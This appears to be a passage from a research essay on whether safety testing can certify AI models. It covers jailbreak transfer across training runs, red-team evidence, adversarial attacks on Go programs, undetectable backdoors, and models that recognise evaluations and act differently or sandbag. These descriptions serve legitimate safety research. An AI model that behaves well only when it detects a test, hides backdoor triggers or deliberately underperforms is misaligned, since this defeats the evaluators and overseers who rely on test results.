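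Two copies of the same pretrained model broke on nearly the same prompts, and the correlation between their failure rates was 0.984 after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained with the same recipe but different pretraining seeds, and slightly lower, 0.779, when the data recipe also differed. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that differed only in the order of safety training, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

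Unlike the models that D'Amour and colleagues described, the models in this experiment didn't all have the same overall score. The pretraining run accounted for about a third of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse. Even so, the result means that a developer who knows the data and the safety training doesn't know which jailbreaks will work. If the developer pretrains the assistant again from the same data, the old jailbreak results are a poor guide to which attack will work best.

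The same results are also some of the best evidence that tested prompts are informative about untested ones. A model's failure rates on 50 random prompts were enough to identify its copy among 75 pretraining runs 98% of the time. The copy's failure rates on the remaining prompts were then an excellent predictor of the model's own. A developer who has tested one version of a model thoroughly could therefore learn a lot about a lightly retrained version from a short test. Models from different runs also had similar weaknesses. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model worked only about 7% less often against another model trained with the same recipe.

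Larger models may differ less from one training run to the next. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones did not. Agreement was less reliable for rare tokens than for common ones, which is a concern for unusual requests, such as those in Gaelic. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent from seed to seed, apart from some outlier runs.

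All of these models are far smaller than leading commercial systems. In Chang's experiment, the effect of the pretraining run was about the same at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and somewhat smaller at a billion. This range is too narrow to show whether the effect disappears in larger models.

### Does accuracy carry over to shifted data?

Another kind of regularity would let a tester predict performance after a shift from performance before it. Talwar recounts studies of image classifiers in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks by the original procedure. Recht and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers did noticeably worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported that models' accuracy on original data correlated with their accuracy on shifted data. Where such a relationship holds, a developer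 can estimate how far a new model's accuracy will drop without collecting new data for that model.

There is less evidence for language models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared ways of predicting a language model's performance on data unlike its training data. Ordinary test performance, measured as loss on familiar data, was the best predictor compared, ahead of geometric properties of the model's weights and activations. Predictions based on it may still be far off.

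In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success under one shift predicts success under another. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on seven others at many points during training. Models that do well on the training dataset also tend to do well elsewhere, so the team first subtracted the score predicted from performance on the training dataset. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one shifted dataset also did so on the others.

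They found no consistent pattern. The same pair of datasets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Two of the models, each fine-tuned on a dataset called SNLI, show what this can mean for a tester:

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (used for training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
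| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Random guessing would score 50% on each dataset. The models are within two points of each other on the first two datasets but 16 and 20 points apart on the other two, with a different model ahead on each. OPT does no better than chance on PAWS. A tester who had only the first two rows could not have predicted these results.

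The study covers only one task, models with at most 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. It doesn't contradict the results for image classifiers, because it removes the relationship between original and shifted accuracy before looking for other patterns. But it suggests that a developer can't test a model under one convenient shift and assume the result holds for the rest.

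Even a perfect correlation would describe only average performance. It could help a developer forecast a failure rate for ordinary users, but it couldn't rule out a single prompt that an attacker could use to make the model fail.

### Which assumptions have support

The best-supported assumption is that closely related models fail on similar prompts. Chang and colleagues found this with all 25 of their data recipes, and it held when they replaced the safety data. This assumption could justify a shorter test after a minor update if nobody has deliberately changed the model's behaviour on a rare trigger. A developer who controls the training process may be able to vouch for that, but an outside tester with black-box access can't.

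There is also fair evidence that average performance varies in a regular way under some natural shifts. This evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, so a developer would have to establish the pattern again for each kind of language task.

Certifying a model for every shift requires a much stronger condition, that a model which is wrong anywhere is wrong often enough for tests to find it. Researchers have proved this for parity functions. For current language models it is only an assumption, and the published backdoors that Srivastava cites are evidence against it when someone may have tampered with the model. It might still hold for models that nobody has tampered with, since training could make isolated failures unlikely.

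## Whether searching for failures can prove there are none

A tester who can't assume that flawed models fail often can search for failures deliberately. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail and use its earlier answers to choose their next attempt. They can find failures that random tests would miss. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the searcher's skill as well as on the model.

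### A lower bound where a certificate needs an upper one

Suppose the best prompt red-teamers find in a week gets the chat assistant to give a recipe for a listed chemical on 30% of tries. A user could send only that prompt, so the assistant's worst-case risk over all distributions is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error. It could be as high as 1, because an untried prompt might work every time. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on worst-case risk, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound.

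Game theorists have the same difficulty with exploitability, which measures how much more the best possible opponent wins against a particular player than against perfect play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that a computer can calculate exploitability exactly for some small games, but not for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states. Any opponent trained against a Go player gives only a lower bound on that player's exploitability.

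The lower bound can fall even if the assistant has not become safer. If the developer retrains the assistant and the red-teamers' best prompt then works on only 2% of tries, the assistant may be safer, or the red-teamers may not have found the prompt that works best against the new version.

### What an adaptive search can miss

Srivastava also uses the randomly placed trigger set, which leaves no clues to its location, to calculate how large a tester's error must be. As before, each input is a trigger with probability ε, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. A coin flip decides whether the tester gets a safe model with average loss ℓ₀ or a copy with average loss ℓ₁ on the triggers. L is the gap between these two losses. The tester must then estimate the model's risk in deployment.

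If the queries miss the trigger set, both models give the same answers, so the tester gives the same estimate for both. But the trigger set makes up a share ε of deployment on average, so the true risks differ by εL on average. No single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava concludes that

expected error ≥ (εL/4) × (1 − mε)

The constant in εL/4 is conservative. A direct calculation gives εL/2, as long as the tested inputs make up a negligible share of deployment inputs.

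If ε is one in a million and L = 1, a search of 100,000 queries has at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger, but the guaranteed error is only about 0.0000002. The deployment distribution was fixed before the trigger set was drawn, so triggers will be rare in deployment and the flaw will hardly matter. Srivastava acknowledges this and says that a much larger gap requires a deployment environment with privileged information, such as the ability to produce triggers nobody else can.

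A certificate for every shift has to allow for a distribution chosen after the trigger set is drawn. Srivastava doesn't give a bound on the error in worst-case risk, but one follows from the same reasoning. Suppose ℓ₁ is higher than ℓ₀. The worst distribution for the flawed model consists entirely of triggers, so its worst-case risk is ℓ₀ + L, while the safe model's is still ℓ₀. If the search misses and the tester estimates r for both models, then

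|r − ℓ₀| + |r − (ℓ₀ + L)| ≥ L

The two models are equally likely, so the average error is at least L/2 whenever the search would miss, and therefore

expected error in worst-case risk ≥ (L/2) × (1 − mε)

This assumes that the trigger set is not empty, which is practically certain when about a million of the 2^40 inputs are triggers.

If the tester sends no queries, the bound is L/2, which is exactly the error of a tester who always answers halfway between the two risks. In the numerical example, that error is 0.5, and 100,000 queries can reduce it to 0.45 at best. The same search and the same flaw gave an error of less than one in a million when the deployment distribution was chosen first.

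### When a failed search is evidence

Real flaws often do leave clues, and a skilled red team may be much more likely to find them than Srivastava's tester is. Kaur, whose likelihood ratio measures the evidence in a clean benchmark, extends it to red teaming. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. "Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, so a determined expert may still get an occasional bad answer. After n independent campaigns that all fail, the tester multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

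[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so a tester who started at 50% would now put the chance at 10%. Kaur calculates that a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence, if the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe one half as often.

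If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, which lowers a 50% probability only to 40%. Even five failed campaigns leave it at about 12%, so together they provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the more discriminating method. If the method succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate why a red team's success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to interpret a failed search.

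The formula counts a whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks counting each prompt as a trial is the most likely way to misuse her method in the evaluator's favour.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit in the formula, which will understate the evidence.

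The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on the control. If a red team broke nine out of ten models trained to give way to flattery, its failure to break the assistant would be good evidence that the assistant doesn't have that weakness. The same formula gives a much weaker result for Srivastava's hidden triggers. With ε at one in a million, q₁ is at most 0.1 after 100,000 queries and q₀ is zero, so a failed search can lower a 50% suspicion no further than 47%.

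### Attack and defence in Go

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers repeatedly attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and later versions built to resist attacks. They could run its neural network on any position but couldn't see the weights, so they had roughly the same access as a black-box tester.

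Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by tricking it into passing too early. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until passing was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

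Repeating the search against the patched program revealed a different weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo using 4,096 "visits" (steps in its search through future moves) per turn, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary generally played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs.

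KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic positions in December 2022. A version from May 2023 won all 50 games in one test against the old adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. All three defences lost to newly trained adversaries. The first two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

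| Program | Visits per move | Games won by a cyclic adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These win rates are lower bounds, and some turned out far too low. At 65,536 visits, the best cyclic adversary against the December 2023 network won only 27% of games, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. The May 2024 network had trained on more adversarial positions, including some from that adversary, but a new adversary beat it in 56% of games at the same number of visits.

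The adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight of the nine did relatively badly, so a tester might similarly have concluded that KataGo had become robust. But the final adversary beat every earlier version, even those with more look-ahead. Tseng and colleagues think the intermediate versions were no more robust than the last one, and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck in training.

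They also found a "gift" attack that did not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary using this attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the computing power KataGo had used.

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the version that had gone through nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make KataGo impractical to exploit. They also warned that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, so the results can't show how common similar flaws are in other AI models.

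Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that attackers who adapted to a defence could often still get past it, although some defences greatly reduced their success rate. These studies include *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), *AutoDojo* (2026) and *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026).

### Could a tester outspend the attackers?

Real attackers also have limited time and money, so if a well-funded tester searches harder than any attacker could and finds nothing, attackers may find nothing either. This is probably the best argument for treating a failed search as a kind of certificate, and the arithmetic supports it for a single attacker.

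Suppose the tester runs 300 independent campaigns against the assistant and all of them fail. The zero-failure bound then gives 95% confidence that such a campaign succeeds at most about 1% of the time. An attacker who is no more skilled than the tester and runs one campaign therefore has at most about a 1% chance of success.

A public assistant may have many attackers. If 1,000 of them each run one campaign with a 1% chance of success, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and that person can post the prompt for everyone else. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success is at most 5%, the tester has to run about 58 times as many campaigns as all the attackers combined (ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58), without a single success. For 1,000 attackers, that is roughly 58,000 campaigns.

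Attackers also have more time than the tester, who may have a month before release, because they can attack the assistant for as long as it is in use. At 1,000 campaigns a month, attackers would run 36,000 in three years, and the tester would need about 2.1 million failed campaigns. The developer can shorten this period by replacing the assistant, or slow the attacks by limiting how many requests each account can send. Neither measure works once the developer has published the weights, since attackers can then run their own copy indefinitely.

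The calculation also assumes that attackers use methods no better than the tester's. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. More games against ordinary opponents would probably not have revealed them. A new search method found them using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The cyclic attack could then be reused without another search. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

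Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness partly by the computing power needed to train a successful adversary. This is a sensible measure, but a search gives only an upper bound on it, because someone may find an attack that needs less. Their final adversary from the nine rounds used 26% of the computing power used to train its victim. A separately trained adversary used less than 5% and beat the same victim in most games at 512 visits. To rule out attackers with a given amount of computing power, a developer would need a lower bound on the computing power that any successful attack requires.

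Some attackers know things that the tester doesn't. Someone who planted a backdoor can trigger it with one query, however many the tester sent. Others may have a closely related model to practise on. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, two copies of the same pretrained model were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks, so an attacker with one copy could privately search it for jailbreaks and then use them on the other. Attacks can also carry over between separately developed systems, though less reliably. Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs.

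Finding and fixing one flaw may not help much against the next attacker. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explained that there are enormously many kinds of cyclic position, and that an adversary will probably find one or two weaknesses somewhat arbitrarily and exploit those "without discovering the numerous others". But if a model has many such weaknesses, a fresh search is likely to find one, so several fresh searches that all fail are good evidence that the model doesn't have many weaknesses of that kind.

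The budget argument therefore seems reasonable when the developer controls who can use the model and for how long. If 200 identified hospital employees use the assistant for a year, and each might run one campaign against it, the tester needs about 11,700 failed campaigns, which an automated red team could probably manage. If the assistant is open to everyone, the developer doesn't know how many attackers there will be or what methods they will have, so the tester has no known budget to exceed.

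## Models that behave differently when they are tested

A model is a fixed map from inputs to outputs, so it can behave differently in a test only if the test inputs differ from the ones it receives in use. They usually do. For example, a developer's test prompts may be tidier than real ones, or may cover the topics that a safety team worries about. Suppose the chat assistant refuses listed requests that look like test prompts and supplies a recipe for all the others. Its trigger set is then every listed request that doesn't look like a test prompt, and moving from testing to deployment is itself the shift that makes it fail.

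A model can come to depend on such a cue by accident or as part of a strategy. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the deployment layouts. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another has the extra goal of taking few steps, so it follows the safe path when there are many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 runs in each setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in testing and 0.024% in deployment, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in testing and 48.4% in deployment. An agent without the extra goal that had merely learned to steer by the guardrails could also do well in testing and badly in deployment.

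### Srivastava's bound for a passive tester

Srivastava calculates how wrong a passive tester can be about such a model's risk in deployment. The tester estimates this risk from m independent inputs drawn from the test distribution. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of deployment inputs. L is again the gap between the average loss on triggers and the average loss ℓ₀ on other inputs.

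As in the adaptive case, the tester faces either a safe model, whose risk is ℓ₀, or a flawed copy that differs from it only on triggers. If the copy does worse there, its deployment risk is ℓ₀ + δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m the test contains no trigger, and the tester has to give both models the same estimate. One estimate can't be close to both risks, so the two errors then average at least δL/2. Srivastava's constant is again half as large as it could be, and for the model on which the tester does worse,

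expected error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose half of all deployment inputs are triggers but only one test input in 10,000 is (δ = 0.5, ε = 10⁻⁴). The flawed model always fails on triggers and never elsewhere, so L = 1. A test of 1,000 inputs contains no triggers 90.5% of the time, so the bound is δL/4 × 0.905, or about 0.11. Using δL/2 instead gives 0.23. A tester who ran no tests and always answered 0.25, halfway between the two possible risks of 0 and 0.5, would be off by 0.25, so testing 1,000 inputs can barely improve on a guess.

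If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance (ε) of containing a trigger, the chance of missing the triggers in m independent tests is (1 − ε)^m, which falls to about 5% after 30,000 tests. But if triggers never occur in testing, ε is zero and the chance of missing them stays at 100%, even after a billion tests.

Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers was proportional to ε, because it assumed a deployment distribution with no connection to the triggers. Here the error is proportional to δ, which is 5,000 times ε in the example. But the passive bound doesn't hold against an adaptive tester who suspects that the guardrails matter, because that tester can remove them and watch what the agent does. The cue defeats such a tester only if the tester can't guess it or can't reproduce it.

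### Triggers that a tester can't produce

Cryptographers have proved that such cues can exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers accept that assumption. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for every training procedure, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient black-box tester can detect. "Efficient" rules out methods that take too long to be practical, such as trying every input. Anyone with the secret key can change the classifier's output on any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

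Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm then sells applicants a service that tells them how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank approves the loan. If the bank checks the classifier's accuracy on its own records, it will find nothing wrong. Even someone who has seen several altered applications can't use them to make a new one.

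Unlike the one-flaw model, which was wrong in a single place, this classifier gives the wrong answer to some nearby version of every application, yet no efficient tester can distinguish it from a classifier without this weakness. Randomized smoothing can neutralise the backdoor if the alterations are small compared with the added noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can plan larger alterations. For some training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from people who inspect the weights.

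Srivastava's trapdoor theorem concerns the deployment distribution. It assumes a one-way function with a trapdoor, a secret that makes the function easy to reverse. Under this assumption, there is a class of models, a test distribution and a deployment distribution for which every deployment input is a trigger (δ = 1), but no efficient tester can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than chance. The theorem requires that the tester can't compute the function the model uses to check for triggers, because a tester who could compute it could make triggers at will. It therefore applies to a check hidden inside the model, but not to one that relies on a service anyone can call.

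Both theorems assume someone who holds a secret and has some influence over the inputs. If a saboteur trained the hospital's assistant but can't send or alter any of its requests, a cryptographic trigger will almost never appear in a letter to a patient. If the assistant is open to the public, the saboteur can send the trigger through an account.

### What a passed test identifies

Santos-Grueiro's main theorem doesn't depend on cryptography. If two models respond identically in every conversation that a test can produce, then each possible test result is as likely for one as for the other, and no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart. A pass therefore shows only that a model belongs to a class of models that look alike under test, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. The theorem assumes that the class contains such models, and its conclusion depends mostly on that assumption.

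Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how different a model's behaviour can be in testing and deployment. Let Z be everything the model can observe, and let R be the setting, which is equally likely to be testing or deployment. The probability of any kind of output can differ between the two settings by at most

√(2 × I(Z; R))

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information, a measure of how much Z reveals about R. Suppose the only difference is a cue that lets the best possible guesser identify the setting 55% of the time, whichever setting it is. The mutual information is then about 0.005 (in natural units), and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the inputs always give the test away, the formula produces a number above 100%, which is no limit at all.

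The total variation bound gives the same 10 points, because the best possible detector distinguishes test inputs from real ones with probability (1 + TV)/2. So if the two were indistinguishable, a model's risk in testing would equal its risk in deployment, whatever its strategy. But the result depends on the best possible detector, so a tester whose detector does no better than chance has not ruled out a better one, which the model itself may contain.

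Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to show that a language model can hide a second way of behaving. It learned to print a "refuse" label when its standing instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. Both labels were harmless, and the training took only a few hundred steps on a single graphics processor. On new user prompts with the original standing instructions, the model printed the intended label every time. A tester who used only the evaluation instructions would have seen only the "refuse" label.

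Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions and ran 2,880 more cases, half meant to signal evaluation and half deployment. The model printed the intended label in only 15.9% of them. Most of the misses were failures of format, because the model printed neither label in two thirds of all cases. In the remaining third, it printed "refuse" 458 times when the instructions signalled evaluation and 501 times when they signalled deployment, and it printed "comply" once.

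This model had evidently learned to respond to particular wording, not a general concept of what a test is. That makes it a poor imitation of a scheming AI, but no easier to test. A tester who suspected that it behaved differently in deployment, and signalled deployment in different words, would have seen the hidden behaviour in one case out of 1,440.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

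Current models can recognise a test without being specially trained to. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without behaving differently, so researchers measure recognition, mentions and changes in behaviour separately. The evidence is strongest for recognition.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest in that family. The scores depend on the method, and they fell by up to 8 points when every model was asked the same questions instead of the ones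 that worked best for it.

Williams and colleagues, the OpenAI team that replays real conversations, measured GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or as real use. One monitor looked for statements in GPT-5.2's private reasoning that it was in an alignment test, and another looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work. In the table, scheming tests check whether the model covertly pursues its own aims, reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to satisfy a grader, and SWE-Bench is a public set of programming tasks.

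| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100.00% | 0.000% | 29.06% |

The copy identified nearly every scheming and reward-hacking test, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned the test in only a minority of them. A tester who searches the reasoning for such remarks will therefore probably miss many cases where the model recognized the test. However, the copy had an advantage because it could read the whole transcript and was asked a direct question. A model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

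Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open models. They looked for an internal signal that separated real use from testing by comparing each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an evaluator. In every model, the signal at its best layer also distinguished real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark better than chance, scoring above 70% on the scale that Li and colleagues used. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The strength of the signal on a given prompt predicted very poorly whether the response would contain such a sign.

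Some models often mention that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs on scheming tests. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator later declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

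There is less evidence about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or removed a model's internal signal that it was being tested. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a remark about testing in the model's reasoning. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

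A model that recognizes every test but behaves the same anyway is no riskier in real use than in testing. But the better a model recognizes tests, the more failures testing could miss. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model behaves safely on everything it takes for a test and fails on 1% of everything else. If it sorts inputs as accurately as the copy of GPT-5.2 did, it would fail one scheming test in a million, but 0.95% of the time in real use. It would have a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 scheming tests in a row.

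The copy classified 99.99% of scheming tests and 5.38% of real conversations as tests, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 94.6 percentage points, apart from sampling error. Passing every scheming test would therefore not be enough to certify a failure rate below 94.6% in real use with the total variation bound.

### Does this require sabotage?

Many researchers would say that planted triggers reveal little about models that companies train in the ordinary way. Srivastava concedes that the theorems use worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models behave like this. Santos-Grueiro's Llama model also learned its two modes because someone trained it on examples of both.

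The ability to recognize tests, at least, does arise without sabotage. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training. The internal signal of this recognition was present before the models were trained to answer users, and that training made it clearer. In the larger Olmo model, the share of responses with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% at the first checkpoint to 6.1% at the last, although nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Li and colleagues cite a report by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that metagaming emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training meant only to improve the model's capabilities.

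Ordinary training might also teach a model to behave differently when it recognises a test. Training can only reward behaviour in the situations it includes. If the work looks graded in all of them, a rule such as "follow the policy when the work looks graded" earns as much reward as "follow the policy". The rule a model learns would depend on details of training that a black-box tester can't see.

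The objection seems to hold for cryptographic triggers, which are very unlikely to appear by accident, but not for the passive bound, which needs only a cue that is rare in tests and common in use. The cues that models pick up in ordinary training may be fairly easy to find. Williams and colleagues read their detector's reasoning and found that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A tester can remove those features and see whether the model's behaviour changes, though this helps only with cues the tester thinks of.

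### Tests built from real usage

A developer can start from real conversations, which contain few signs of a test, instead of looking for cues one at a time. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations, the detector classified 5.12% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.38% for live conversations. The model in the extreme case above, which fails on 1% of the inputs it doesn't take for tests, would fail on about 0.95% of replays. A tester would need 315 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with about 3 million scheming tests.

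Replay can therefore support a zero-failure bound for ordinary traffic, provided that future conversations resemble the sample and the model behaves the same on replays as on live requests. It is also useful for forecasting large changes in the rate of misbehaviour. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, OpenAI had a conventional test for 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Before release, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the conventional test did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

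Agents are harder to test this way because they run commands and edit files, and the result of each action depends on systems outside the conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses. It had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, and records of similar calls. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge shown a real continuation and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

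Outside testers rarely have a company's private logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. The full study used WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. That accuracy is informative but far too low to certify a model.

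A model might recognize even a replay of private logs as a test. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier answers. Li and colleagues found that the older model's identity affected how test-like a transcript seemed, even after the judging model rewrote the last nine messages. The close match between 5.12% and 5.38% doesn't rule this out, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. The detector was also distinguishing tests from real use, which is easier than distinguishing a replay from a live conversation, and a model might rely on cues that matter only for the harder task.

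Some cues can't appear in a replay. Old conversations don't include references to later events, requests for things that only the new model can do, or new attacks that people will invent for it. OpenAI's sample also left out business customers, programmers who reach the models through their own software, and every conversation with an attached file. If the assistant gives recipes only to people who upload a document, a million replays from that sample would not reveal it.

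## Guarantees that rely on abstaining or on data from deployment

Replaying old logs doesn't test inputs that users first send after release. Researchers have still proved guarantees that cover completely new inputs, including ones chosen by an attacker. The impossibility argument doesn't apply to these guarantees because they let the system abstain without counting it as an error and use a sample of inputs from the deployment.

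A system that always abstains never makes an error, so a useful guarantee must also limit how often the system abstains.

### PQ learning

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced a setting called PQ learning. The learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution Q, which may be any distribution at all. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that h will answer. With high probability, both of these rates must be small:

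- the abstention rate on P, which is the share of inputs from P that lie outside S
- the error rate on Q, which is the share of inputs from Q that lie in S and that h gets wrong

The theorem assumes that the correct answers follow one fixed function in both distributions, and that this function belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on P is then at most ε* and the error rate on Q is at most 2ε*, where

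ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, so with a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the formula limits abstention on P to 1.5% and errors on Q to 3.1%. A class with a VC dimension of a billion, which is plausible for a large neural network, would need about 25 trillion labelled examples to reduce ε* to 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as much data, compared with about ten times when the distribution stays the same.

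Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

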